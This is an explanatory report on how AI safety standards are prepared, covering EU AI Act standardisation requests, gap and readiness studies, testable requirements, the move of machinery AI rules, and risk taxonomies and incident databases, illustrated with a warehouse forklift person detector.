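# Identifying safety standardisation needs for AI: what technical studies can establish before standards are written

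## What a safety standard is and what is studied before one is written

A safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a published document that sets out what developers should do, or what their systems should achieve, to prevent those systems from harming people. Committees of experts within standards bodies write these documents. The main international bodies are ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), which run a joint AI subcommittee, SC 42. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, the regional counterparts of ISO and IEC, do most of this work through their joint committee, JTC 21. A committee typically needs technical work to draw on before it can draft anything useful. Regulators, research institutes and the standards bodies themselves study which hazards matter, what existing standards already cover, and whether anyone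 knows enough to write a workable rule. A technical study made before drafting begins is a *preparatory study*.

### What counts as a safety standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), defines a standard as a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for people to use repeatedly. It must rest on consensus, and a recognised body must have approved it. This is the usual definition, and it comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a 2004 vocabulary. The EU's definition, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), adds that compliance is not compulsory. A company's internal safety policy is therefore not a standard, even if many competitors copy it. Nativi and De Nigris (2021), in *AI Standardisation Landscape*, call a practice that becomes accepted through such copying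 a de facto standard. A de facto standard can later become an official one, as the PDF file format did through ISO in 2008.

Safety plays only a small part in these definitions. The EU regulation lists it among many things a standard may specify, along with interoperability, dimensions and labelling. A document is a safety standard if the purpose of its requirements is to prevent harm to people. The purpose of the Ethernet standard, by contrast, is to let equipment from different makers connect.

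With AI the distinction is easy to miss, because "risk" can mean risk to the organisation. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), says that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. The EU's AI Act is concerned with the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. For example, a bank can effectively manage the risk that its credit-scoring model loses money without considering what happens to applicants whom the model wrongly turns down.

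### Five kinds of document

Standards bodies publish several kinds of document, which differ in how strongly they commit anyone. Technical reports are at the low end because they provide information but set no requirements. ISO says they typically contain survey data, experimental results or an account of the state of the art. One example is ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly.

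A technical specification goes further and can contain requirements. ISO uses it where the technology is still developing or where experts cannot yet agree on a full standard, and publishes it partly to collect feedback. One example is ISO/IEC TS 4213, on assessing how well machine-learning systems classify things. A publicly available specification meets an urgent market need. It is based on consensus within an ISO working group or an outside organisation, and within six years, ISO must either convert it into an international standard or withdraw it.

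The international standard is the core product of ISO and IEC. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers management systems for organisations that work with AI. The last type is the *harmonised standard*, a European standard that a recognised European body adopts at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The first for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management systems for providers of high-risk AI, which CEN and CENELEC published in 2026. Its subject is close to that of ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission asked for a new document because the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

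A technical report, though less formal than a standard, can itself serve as a preparatory study. NIST recommends reports and guidelines as a way to trade some rigour for speed, since they take less time and represent a less thorough consensus. They may also supply the basis for a later standard, though NIST observed that some of SC 42's reports had not led directly to standards that anyone could put into operation.

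### What a standard applies to, and what it asks for

A *horizontal* standard applies across sectors, and a *vertical* one applies to a single sector or product. EN 18286 is horizontal because a maker of recruitment software and an operator of AI in a power grid can both use it. SC 42's project on AI in health informatics, planned as a technical report, is vertical. The JRC wants the standards for the AI Act to be horizontal as far as possible, with sector-specific additions where needed. It also allows for additions for particular types of system, such as computer vision or language processing, which would apply across sectors.

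Requirements can also be divided into process and performance requirements. A *process requirement* specifies what the developer must do. EN 18286 consists largely of these because it covers how a provider defines, implements and maintains a quality management system. Two companies can both follow it faithfully and still sell systems of quite different quality. A *performance requirement* specifies what the system must achieve and leaves the method open. An invented example is "the detector shall find at least 99.9% of people within ten metres, on a specified set of test images".

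NIST favours performance requirements because they leave developers room to find their own solutions. But these requirements depend on agreed measurements, and where those are missing, NIST regards process-oriented documents as especially important. So a committee may end up with process requirements because nobody has yet worked out how to measure the result.

### Machine-learning components

A *machine-learning component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules that a programmer wrote. In a hypothetical self-driving warehouse forklift, the only machine-learning component is a neural network that marks any person it finds in camera images. Ordinary software then works out the distance to the person and, if they are too close, cuts the motor and applies the brakes.

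An engineer can read the braking code, compare it with its specification ("stop if a person is within three metres") and test the boundary. The network contains no line that defines a person; its developers instead trained it on labelled pictures until its answers were mostly right. How it responds to a worker crouching behind a pallet depends heavily on whether the pictures included anything similar. This is why the JRC emphasises the statistical properties of datasets, such as whether they are representative, correct and complete. It warns that flaws in the data often lead to unexpected risks once the system is running.

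Whether a component's error causes harm depends on the rest of the system. If the network misses a person in one video frame and finds her in the next, the forklift may still have room to stop. At twice the speed, the same miss could kill her. An error rate therefore means little for safety without a description of the rest of the machine and its *operating conditions* (the range of places, weather, users and tasks in which the system is meant to work). The component may also come from another company. The JRC expects the AI Act's standards to cover high-risk systems that contain a general-purpose model.

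### Standards in EU law and in the United States

In the EU, a standard can carry legal weight even though nobody has to follow it. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets *essential requirements* for high-risk systems, which are general safety objectives on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness. Harmonised standards supply the technical detail. The European Commission orders them through a *standardisation request* (it issued one for the AI Act in 2023 and another in 2025), the standards bodies draft and vote on them, and the Commission checks the result against the law. If a standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that maps its clauses to the Act's requirements. A provider who follows the cited standard then gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities assume the system meets the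 requirements the standard covers and bear the burden of proof if they disagree. A document that contains only guidance cannot have this effect. Providers who don't follow the standard must interpret the legal text on their own, as Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) explain in *Standard Setting*. EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, well before the high-risk rules apply. Lawmakers have postponed those rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

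The United States has relied on voluntary adoption of standards. NIST's plan, written under an executive order of October 2023 that President Trump revoked in January 2025, described a system in which private organisations lead and the federal government is one participant among many. Agencies fund research, send experts to committees and sometimes refer to standards in regulation or procurement. They do not usually direct a committee to write a particular standard, and NIST explicitly contrasted this approach with those of the EU and China. In its view, voluntary standards adapt faster to changes in technology and are easier for adopters to fit to their own circumstances. But a voluntary standard works only if companies find it useful enough to adopt, and it is hard to tell whether they have. Most standards bodies do not track the effect of what they publish, and NIST calls download and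 sales figures loose proxies at best.

### From a question to a testable clause

Preparatory studies support a series of tasks that lead to a written standard. The first is to decide which systems and harms the standard will cover and which law is relevant. For the driverless forklift, someone must decide whether the standard will cover all driverless vehicles in warehouses or only the part that detects people, and whether it will address only injury or also other harms, such as the surveillance of workers.

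The next step is to search for hazards. Analysts can start from a *risk taxonomy*, an ordered list of the kinds of harm or hazard that AI can cause. They then carry out a *hazard analysis*, which identifies how one particular system could cause harm. For example, the network might miss a crouching worker, dust might cover a lens, or the vehicle might brake so hard that its load falls on someone. Each hazard suggests something a standard might require.

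A *gap analysis* compares those needs, or the requirements of a law, with what existing standards cover. Nativi and De Nigris did this for the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. They collected AI standards from earlier surveys, standards bodies' websites and experts, kept those that dealt with AI risks, and mapped them onto the proposed requirements. They read a smaller group in full, scored how suitable each document was for putting the requirements into practice, and used the results to look for gaps. They took the requirements from the proposal and did not study the hazards behind them.

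A gap can be filled only if enough scientific knowledge and agreement exist to write a usable standard on the topic, a condition called *readiness*. NIST sorted AI topics into three tiers by readiness. It warned that a standard written ahead of the science may prove "ill-founded or even counterproductive", and that one published after the technology has moved on is of no use.

The remaining step is to draft clauses that someone can check. A requirement is *testable* if two competent testers would reach the same verdict on the same system. "The detector shall be sufficiently robust" fails because testers will disagree about what is sufficient. A better clause specifies the conditions (lighting, distance, clothing, posture), the measure, the test procedure and the result that counts as a pass. The JRC similarly calls for precise wording that makes trustworthiness verifiable, and warns that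 a large number of abstract or open requirements would do more harm than good. *Conformity assessment* is the process of checking that a product or provider meets the requirements, and either the provider or an outside body may carry it out.

Most of this work can happen before the formal procedure begins. ISO/IEC rules provide for a preliminary work item and a new work item proposal before the successive drafts. EU law also provides for preparatory research, as Regulation 1025/2012 requires the Commission's research facilities to give the European standards bodies scientific input.

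### Facts, forecasts and choices

How much a preparatory study can establish depends on the kind of question it addresses. Some questions are factual, such as whether any published standard requires an AI system to keep logs, or how often a particular network misses crouching workers in a given set of images under given lighting. A careful study can settle these questions, and another team that repeats the work should get the same answer. Even so, there are practical limits. For example, Nativi and De Nigris chose the documents for their close reading partly by whether they could obtain the text.

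Other questions require forecasts, such as whether a test method will still suit the systems on sale in three years, or whether the experts on a committee will agree on a threshold. Studies can offer only reasoned estimates here. For instance, Pouget and colleagues think it unlikely that the AI Act's standards will contain numerical limits like those in food safety, where a laboratory can check a sample against a maximum lead content. They argue that AI is too diverse and lacks the decades of experience with stable product types that food experts can draw on. Their argument is good, but no one can confirm the prediction until the standards are finished.

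A standard also involves choices about acceptable risk. The AI Act requires that the risk remaining after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable", and Pouget and colleagues ask to whom it should be acceptable. If the forklift's makers set the detector to be more sensitive, it misses fewer people, but the forklift also stops for shadows, which slows the warehouse and may tempt the staff to switch the detector off. A study can measure and plot that trade-off, but it cannot determine how much extra danger to workers is acceptable in exchange for fewer false stops.

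Someone with the authority to do so has to decide how much risk is acceptable. That may be the legislature, or the committee and the national standards bodies, whose representatives alone decide under EU law whether to adopt a standard that the Commission has requested. It may also be the provider. The JRC doubts that standards can prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, and would have them state instead how a provider should select and justify a threshold. Such a standard would leave much of the choice about acceptable risk to the provider, within whatever criteria the committee could agree on.

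In practice, facts, forecasts and choices come mixed together. Laboratories can measure the lead in food, and toxicologists can establish what a given dose does to a child, but a limit on lead also depends on a decision about how much harm to tolerate. Judging a topic "ready" for a standard involves all three. Whether a measurement method exists is a fact, whether the technology will stay stable for long enough is a forecast, and how long people should go without a standard while the science improves is a choice.

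## How regulators decide what AI safety standards must cover

In the EU, the European Commission sets the initial scope of a safety standard when it decides what to request. CEN and CENELEC may refuse a standardisation request, but once they accept one, it determines which systems, harms and legal requirements their committees work on. Later studies of hazards or gaps mostly stay within the same limits. Other governments leave more of the choice to industry, sector regulators, or whoever carries out the studies.

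### The two European requests

The first request for AI standards was the European Commission's *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), known as M/593. The AI Act was still a bill, but the Commission wanted drafting of the standards to start early. The request named ten areas: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, record keeping through logs, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission took these areas from the requirements in its own bill rather than from, for example, accident records. The bill built on the work of an expert group the Commission had set up in 2018.

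Some of the changes made before adoption were plainly political. No technical study could have determined, for example, whether a robustness standard should serve European sovereignty. The European Commission circulated its *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) in December 2022 and allowed about four weeks for comments. The draft's recitals listed the EU's "digital sovereignty" among the aims the standards should serve, and told CEN and CENELEC to report any "undue interference" with those aims. The Commission dropped both points from the recitals of the final decision.

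The second request, M/613, is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). By then the Act was law, so the Commission could ask for harmonised standards, which give a presumption of conformity. The Commission kept the same ten areas and rewrote the detailed demands to fit the Act's final text. It set a new deadline only ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC missed it, as they had missed the first, according to the European Parliament's briefing on the law's timetable, *AI Act* (2025).

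### What the Commission demanded and what it left open

The Commission gave much the same instruction for eight of the ten areas in M/613, requiring the standards to "comprehensively cover all elements" of a particular provision of the Act. For risk management, the provision is Article 9. The Commission also defined risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and described risk management as a "continuous, iterative process" that runs throughout the system's life. In the 2022 draft, it had also asked for the risk management of an AI safety component to fit into that of the whole product. A forklift maker, for example, would assess the person detector together with the brakes. But the Commission did not say how the committees should weigh a rare death against frequent minor injuries, or how much risk is acceptable.

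M/613 gives even less detail on robustness and simply refers to Article 15(4) of the Act. The 2022 draft was a little more specific. Under it, standards were to consider "relevant sources of errors, faults and inconsistencies" and the system's interactions with its environment. It specifically mentioned systems that keep learning after sale, whose outputs can influence the data they later learn from and so create feedback loops. Neither version contains a test, a pass mark or a list of disturbances a system should withstand.

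*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness under the AI Act, shows how much standards committees still have to specify. They must state which aspect of performance should hold steady, against which disturbances, and in what surroundings, because a system can be robust in one respect and not in another. For example, a forklift's detector might cope well with flickering lights but fail when dust covers the lens. The Commission asked for a range of technical options that providers could assess for their own systems, but the paper finds that the planned standards, which focus on horizontal coverage, do not yet offer that much detail.

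The Commission wrote more in its own words about accuracy than about any other area. It wants "an appropriate level of accuracy" and standards that oblige providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their metrics and levels. Each provider therefore chooses its own metrics and levels, and the standard governs how it does so. The committees may also set metrics for particular kinds of system where they judge this to be "justified".

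The Commission defined accuracy broadly, as a system's capability to do the task it was designed for, and warned against confusing it with statistical accuracy. The distinction matters for safety because, if one patient in a hundred has cancer, a program that calls everyone healthy is right 99% of the time but misses every case. Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request*, notes that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had raised this problem with the bill in early 2022. He welcomes the definition but still finds the word misleading.

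The Commission was also unclear about whether it wanted process or performance requirements. In the recitals of M/613 it describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", but in the annex it asks for "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based" specifications of safety and performance requirements. A committee could cite the recitals to justify a limit on missed detections, or the annex to justify a rule about how developers document their testing.

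Both the 2022 draft and M/613 tie the standards to the "state of the art", which the Commission defines as accepted good practice that rests on consolidated science and experience. The definition does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. This is sensible for lifts and boilers, but for some machine-learning problems there may be promising research but no accepted practice. The Commission did not explain what a committee should write in that case.

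The Commission specified in detail how standards must relate to the law, but left most of the engineering to the committees. Annex Z, the part of each harmonised standard that maps its clauses to the Act, must also list any relevant requirements the standard fails to cover. Committees should avoid chains of references in which one standard refers to a second and the second to a third. They may not claim that a clause covers the legal requirement if it only refers to another standard. The ten areas led to many more documents, and the Joint Research Centre reported that by 2024 JTC 21 had listed 37 standardisation activities in support of the Act.

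That division of labour assumes that the committees can do the work they are given. Shrishak doubts that standards bodies have the expertise or the incentive to judge effects on fundamental rights. The Commission wrote in M/593 that the public interest should have a prominent role, but he sees no clear way for the Commission to check this when some participants' business models may conflict with that interest. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group concerned about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process, later complained about the Commission to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry.

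### How scope limits what a study can find

A study that measures existing standards against a request can only find gaps in the areas the request names. For example, Article 40 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to also ask for documents on reducing the energy and other resources that high-risk systems consume, but none of the ten areas in request M/613 deals with this. A study that checks only those ten areas could report complete coverage and miss an omission that is clear from the Act itself.

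Both requests concern high-risk systems, and the Commission has made no request for general-purpose models. M/613 also covers only harms that arise from a system's "design and development" in view of its intended purpose. The standards therefore don't cover a warehouse manager letting an untrained person drive the forklift, except to the extent that the maker could have foreseen this and designed for it.

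Definitions can also shift the boundary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to specify that AI used solely for such purposes as convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The forklift's person detector is clearly a safety component. A program that plans routes to save battery power probably is not, unless a bad route could send the vehicle down a ramp too steep for its load. So analysts sometimes have to study a system's hazards before anyone can say whether it falls within the scope, even though the scope is supposed to determine which systems they examine.

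### Risk to people and risk to organisations

The most important limit of existing international standards is that they address risks to the organisation that uses AI, while the AI Act addresses risks to the people affected. In its 2024 brief, the Joint Research Centre gave this difference as a main reason why the standards are insufficient for the Act.

Risk to a company and risk to people can lead to different decisions about the same hazard. Suppose a forklift maker learns that its detector sometimes misses people who are kneeling. The company risks lawsuits and lost orders, and it can manage much of that risk by buying insurance, but insurance doesn't protect the people the detector misses. An auditor who checked only whether the company had identified its risks and kept them within its own tolerance could still pass the company.

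The JRC's second objection is that much of the international work covers organisations rather than products. A management standard is used to check whether a company has sound procedures. The JRC wants standards that also cover the product, from the first design to monitoring after sale, and require test evidence that the precautions work. It suggests modelling these on the harmonised standards for other EU product safety laws, with additions for software and fundamental rights.

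The international standards allow a company to make "injure nobody" one of its objectives, but they would then protect people only if the company chose to adopt that objective. Some international documents do address effects outside the company. ISO/IEC 42005, for instance, covers how to assess an AI system's effects on individuals and society, but it offers only guidance, so it cannot support a presumption of conformity.

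The argument is weaker for technical methods. A procedure for measuring how a neural network responds to blurred images works equally well whoever bears the risk. The JRC accepts this in practice, and its judgement of existing work varies a good deal from one area to the next:

| Area | Existing international work, in the Joint Research Centre's view | What it would leave to each provider |
|---|---|---|
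| Risk management | Very different aims and definitions | The specific measures against each risk |
| Data governance and quality | Lacks measures tailored to risks to people | The choice of quality metrics, backed by evidence |
| Record keeping | Not assessed | Which events to log beyond a common minimum |
| Transparency | A planned ISO/IEC taxonomy could be a solid foundation | The content of the information for each system |
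| Human oversight | Not assessed | The choice of oversight measures |
| Accuracy | Standards in progress for some types of system, such as computer vision | Metrics and thresholds |
| Robustness | Covers some techniques for some types of system | The choice of techniques and metrics |
| Cybersecurity | Useful for the underlying computer systems; mostly guidance on attacks specific to AI | The concrete security measures |
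| Quality management | Some usable clauses in ISO/IEC 42001 | How to fit the system into existing processes |
| Conformity assessment | Generic principles to build on | Not discussed |

The JRC treats most of the other areas the way it treats accuracy thresholds. The standard would set rules for choosing, testing and justifying a safety measure, and the provider would pick the measure. This is because the request is so broad that, for example, no single accuracy threshold could suit both a recruitment program and a forklift.

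The Commission took a similar position on international standards. In 2023 it had allowed CEN and CENELEC to adopt ISO and IEC documents as European standards where suitable, and said that cooperation must respect European values. In M/613 it said that harmonised standards should not be based on international ones "unless compatibility with the purpose and approach" of the Act can be ensured. A harmonised standard that relies on a document with a different focus must explain the difference in its foreword and Annex Z. The JRC is part of the Commission, so this agreement doesn't independently confirm the JRC's argument. But a study that finds an ISO standard on the right subject still has to check whether its purpose and approach are compatible with the Act.

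### Moving machinery to a different law

Lawmakers can also change the scope after the studies have begun, as they did for machinery. Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two groups. Makers of Section A products, such as medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, as well as the rules of the product law. Very little of the Act applies directly to Section B products, such as aircraft, and its requirements reach manufacturers through their sector's own law. The EU's amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026. The change covers machines that are themselves high-risk AI systems and machines that contain AI as a safety component, like the forklift with its person detector.

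The Commission must now write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules that Parliament and the member states' governments empower it to make. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, along with its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must give a level of protection "consistent with" the Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer who follows the relevant harmonised standards under the AI Act is presumed to conform with the AI requirements for machinery.

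Lawmakers justified the move by saying that the two laws might overlap, that machinery has a specific nature, and that the rules for it needed simplifying. These reasons have some merit. The European Commission had already requested machinery standards separately in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 20.1.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), so a forklift maker would have had to reconcile two sets of standards as well as two laws. Engineers who certify brakes and guards under the Machinery Regulation could reasonably prefer to find the rules for an AI brake in the same place.

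The European Trade Union Confederation objects. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The emergency brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The AI Act has rules on data, logging and human oversight for such systems, but Ståhl and Romani say the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent rules specific to AI. They fear the Commission will transfer a weaker version of the Act's rules. They don't accept the Act's standards as a substitute in the meantime, because a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. They also argue that the Act already had ways to avoid duplication.

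The amendment supports them on duplication. Its recitals list three provisions of the Act that let manufacturers fold AI checks into their existing risk and quality systems, and give no example of an overlap in machinery that those provisions could not resolve. The worry about a gap before 2028 is less convincing, because the same amendment postponed the high-risk rules to August 2028 for the products that remain in Section A. Medical device makers therefore do not have to meet those rules before then either. The difference is that they can already read the requirements, whereas forklift makers have to wait for the Commission to write theirs.

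Lawmakers told the Commission to add "health and safety requirements" to the Machinery Regulation, but the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, and it is an open question whether the new requirements will too. A detector that misses workers with dark skin more often endangers them, so a safety rule can address it. If the employer uses the same cameras to time workers' breaks, nobody gets hurt, and it is less clear that the requirements would apply. The duty to keep protection consistent with the Act suggests they should cover such harms, but no preparatory study can settle this before the Commission publishes its text.

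The amendment also requires the Commission to ask for standards that help manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and a product law. Such studies will now also be needed to compare the two sets of requirements for the same product and work out where one test could satisfy both.

### India, the United Kingdom and the United States

A country can also look for standardisation needs in other countries' rules. Datta did this in *Study of Artificial Intelligence Regulations to Identify Standardization Opportunities*, written in 2024 during a summer internship at the Bureau of Indian Standards, India's national standards body. Datta collected 15 laws, bills, strategies and sets of principles from around the world and rated each requirement as fulfilled, partially fulfilled or not fulfilled by published and planned AI standards. Datta then made ten recommendations, including standards on classifying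 AI systems by risk, on the authenticity of AI-generated content, and on redress for people harmed by AI decisions.

The method requires few resources and can show a country's companies what foreign customers and authorities will soon expect. Its weakness is that it treats every requirement as a candidate for a standard. China's 2017 development plan lists collaboration among machines as a research priority, so Datta recommends a standard on swarm intelligence. Datta also recommends standards to ensure fair competition, which competition law normally covers.

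The matching is also loose. Datta rated five of eleven requirements from the AI Act as fulfilled and the other six as partially fulfilled. Datta counted penalties as fulfilled because ISO/IEC 42001 has a clause on corrective action, but that clause covers what a company does about its own failures and is no substitute for a fine from a public authority. Datta also counted the Act's quality management requirement as fulfilled by a standard on data quality. Even ISO/IEC 42001, a much closer match, differs from the Act in its objectives and approach, according to the JRC.

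The United Kingdom's 2023 white paper, one of Datta's 15 documents, set out broad principles, including safety, fairness and contestability, and relied on existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. This lets medical device and workplace regulators set different requirements, but it gives a preparatory study very little to measure standards against. Datta rated the principle of "safety, security and robustness" as fulfilled by three ISO/IEC standards, one of which gives guidance on risk management. The EU's more detailed requirement on risk management was rated only partially fulfilled, although the same standards were available. A vaguer requirement is easier to fulfil, so a finding of "no gap" may reflect the vagueness of the requirement more than the adequacy of the standards.

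In the United States, which relies on voluntary standards, NIST sought public comment on a draft of its 2024 plan, and the final version offered priorities that private standards bodies could take up or ignore. Even the executive order behind that plan, since revoked, worked mainly through guidance. It called for benchmarks to evaluate AI capabilities that could cause harm, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, an area where Datta found no adequate standard. These dangers are quite different from the ones that led the EU to its ten areas. The American approach makes it easier to add a new hazard, since nobody has to amend a law or reissue a request. But nobody is required to write a standard for a hazard if no company or expert wants to work on it.

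## How risk taxonomies and hazard analysis produce candidate requirements

The European Commission took the ten areas in its request from a bill. A study can also start from the dangers of AI. It can go through a risk taxonomy and check whether the standard needs a rule about each entry, or it can take a single system, such as a particular forklift, and work out how that system could hurt someone. A taxonomy covers many more dangers, but its entries are usually too general to turn into rules that an engineer could follow.

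### Four taxonomies

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a taxonomy built from other taxonomies. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues created it because writers on AI risk often use one word for several problems (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Their search found 17,288 articles. They screened 7,945 and stopped when machine-learning software indicated that the rest were unlikely to be relevant. They read 91 in full and kept 43. Experts' recommendations had added 31 more by December 2025, and the 74 documents yielded 1,725 risks. The first version, released in August 2024, had about 770, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

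Slattery and colleagues sorted the extracted risks by adjusting two existing classifications until the risks fitted. Their causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Their domain taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. The domains include misinformation, malicious use, and "AI system safety, failures and limitations".

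AI 600-1 (2024), the generative AI companion to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They include easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons, "confabulation" (confidently stated falsehoods), harmful bias, and the use of components from poorly vetted suppliers. NIST included only risks for which it saw empirical evidence at the time and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. It also suggests actions against each risk, but its working group focused on governance, the provenance of content, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents. Most of the suggested actions therefore concern those four subjects, and draft clauses based on them would have the same emphasis.

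MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, needed a taxonomy for testing chatbots. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the taxonomy's twelve categories of hazardous content. Five are physical hazards, such as violent crimes and self-harm, and five are nonphysical, such as defamation and hate. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, are contextual, meaning they may be harmless in some products, and testers can leave them out. A working group open to anyone, though made up mostly of researchers and engineers, chose the categories by consensus, and MLCommons still uses twelve.

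In China, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, produced the taxonomy. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) separates risks inherent in the technology from risks that arise when people apply it. According to SESEC, a European project that reports on Chinese standardisation, a later list identifies key standards for reducing three types of inherent risk (in models and algorithms, in data, and in systems) and four types of application risk (to networks, physical safety, cognition and ethics). An annex maps the standards to the framework, so readers can see which risk a standard addresses and which risks no standard addresses.

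TC260 revised the framework a year later. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes a third category of risk, for the wider effects of large-scale use, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies. The committee also regrouped its safety guidelines by stage in the system's life, whereas the first version had grouped them by who should act. Both groupings are useful to someone drafting a standard, because a requirement has to specify who must do something and when.

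### What they classify and where they overlap

The four taxonomies sort different things, so their categories don't line up:

| Taxonomy | What it sorts | Divisions | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues, causal | Causes | Human or AI, intent, timing | Risks with too little information about their cause |
| Slattery and colleagues, domain | Hazards and harms | 7 domains, 24 subdomains | Frameworks confined to one sector |
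| NIST | A mixture of outcomes, things at risk, and sources | 12 risks | Speculative risks |
| Ghosh and colleagues | The content of a chatbot's answers | 12 categories in 3 groups | Harms that build up over a long conversation |
| TC260, first version | Where the risk arises, in the technology or its use | 2 categories, 7 types | Job losses and energy use |

Even the meaning of "hazard" varies. Ghosh and colleagues define it as a potential source of harm, but in practice they apply the term to text, and they note that they did not develop the taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm. For example, under their rule for specialised advice, a chatbot's answer to a medical question passes if it includes a suitable disclaimer, and labellers don't check whether the advice is correct. The rule would therefore pass a dangerously wrong dose with a disclaimer and fail a correct one without it.

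But these definitions are closer to usable requirements than anything in the other three taxonomies. Each category describes what an answer may contain and what content makes it unacceptable. Under defamation, for example, a false and damaging claim is acceptable if its subject has been dead for at least 25 years. The working group had to choose that number because research could not have established it.

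What a risk list includes depends heavily on its purpose, as the lists from NIST and MLCommons show. Both cover weapons, privacy, intellectual property and hateful content. MLCommons has separate categories for violence, hate and self-harm, which NIST groups under one heading, and it adds a category for defamation. Unlike NIST, MLCommons has no category for environmental impacts, suppliers' components or people's over-reliance on AI, because its list is for testing single answers from a chatbot, and such a test could not detect these risks.

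In a larger comparison, Slattery and colleagues found that the frameworks they collected cover 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and that none covers more than 20. More than three quarters cover the safety and failures of AI systems, but only 7% cover risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% cover the welfare of AI systems. A committee that used one published framework as its checklist would therefore probably miss many risks. The averages exaggerate the problem somewhat, because many frameworks were not meant to be complete. For instance, 13 of the 74 documents deal only with large language models.

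Taxonomies are most useful in preparing standards when they give people from different fields a shared vocabulary and make omissions visible. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, and the same checklist works for laws and standards. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports on a project in which CSET and MIT researchers mapped over 1,000 governance documents to taxonomies of risks, sectors and other features.

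The repository excludes documents in languages other than English and documents about a single sector, so someone preparing a vertical standard for medical diagnosis or warehouse vehicles would need to search again. Slattery and colleagues haven't tested whether independent users would put the same risk in the same category. If users disagree, two committees could consult the same checklist and reach different conclusions about what is missing.

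### Likelihood, severity and reported incidents

A list of 1,725 risks does not show which ones should get a requirement first. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. NIST doesn't rate any of its twelve risks for likelihood or severity. How often a risk appears in the literature is a poor substitute for such ratings, because authors read each other's lists and a risk can be widely discussed even if it rarely occurs.

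TC260's second version goes further than the others by grading risk on five levels, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on how intelligent the system is and on where and how widely people use it. TC260 has invited experts to help write a national standard on this kind of grading. The three factors are reasonable proxies for risk, but none of them measures how often accidents happen. Even a reliable grade would not determine a threshold, such as how many pedestrians a forklift graded as a "major" risk may fail to detect.

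Incident databases can supply some of the missing evidence. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which also runs the repository, has an incident tracker that classifies reported incidents by risk domain, cause, type of harm and severity. A committee can use it to check whether the harms on its list have been reported and how severe they were. Other researchers have built taxonomies directly from incidents. The initiative recently added two of these to the repository, one by Li and colleagues based on 499 reported failures of generative AI, and one by Stanley and Lettie based on 135 incidents with chatbots. Stanley and Lettie also linked their risks to possible mitigations, which a committee can use as a starting point for drafting requirements.

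An incident enters an incident database only if someone notices the harm, blames an AI system for it and makes it public. If a chatbot gives an offensive answer, a journalist can print a screenshot of it. In the forklift scenario that Ståhl and Romani imagine, the driver brakes just in time and nobody is hurt. A real event like that would probably never reach a database, although it would be very informative about the detector. Severe harms are also more likely to make the news than mild ones, so the average severity in a database will tend to be too high.

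Incident counts don't include hours of operation, so nobody can turn them into a rate. Ten reported injuries might come from a hundred machines or a hundred thousand. It is also hard to attribute injuries to AI. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI that acts in the physical world, cites several reports of more industrial injuries after the introduction of AI-controlled robots. The increase might be due to the AI, or to faster work and more machines on the floor.

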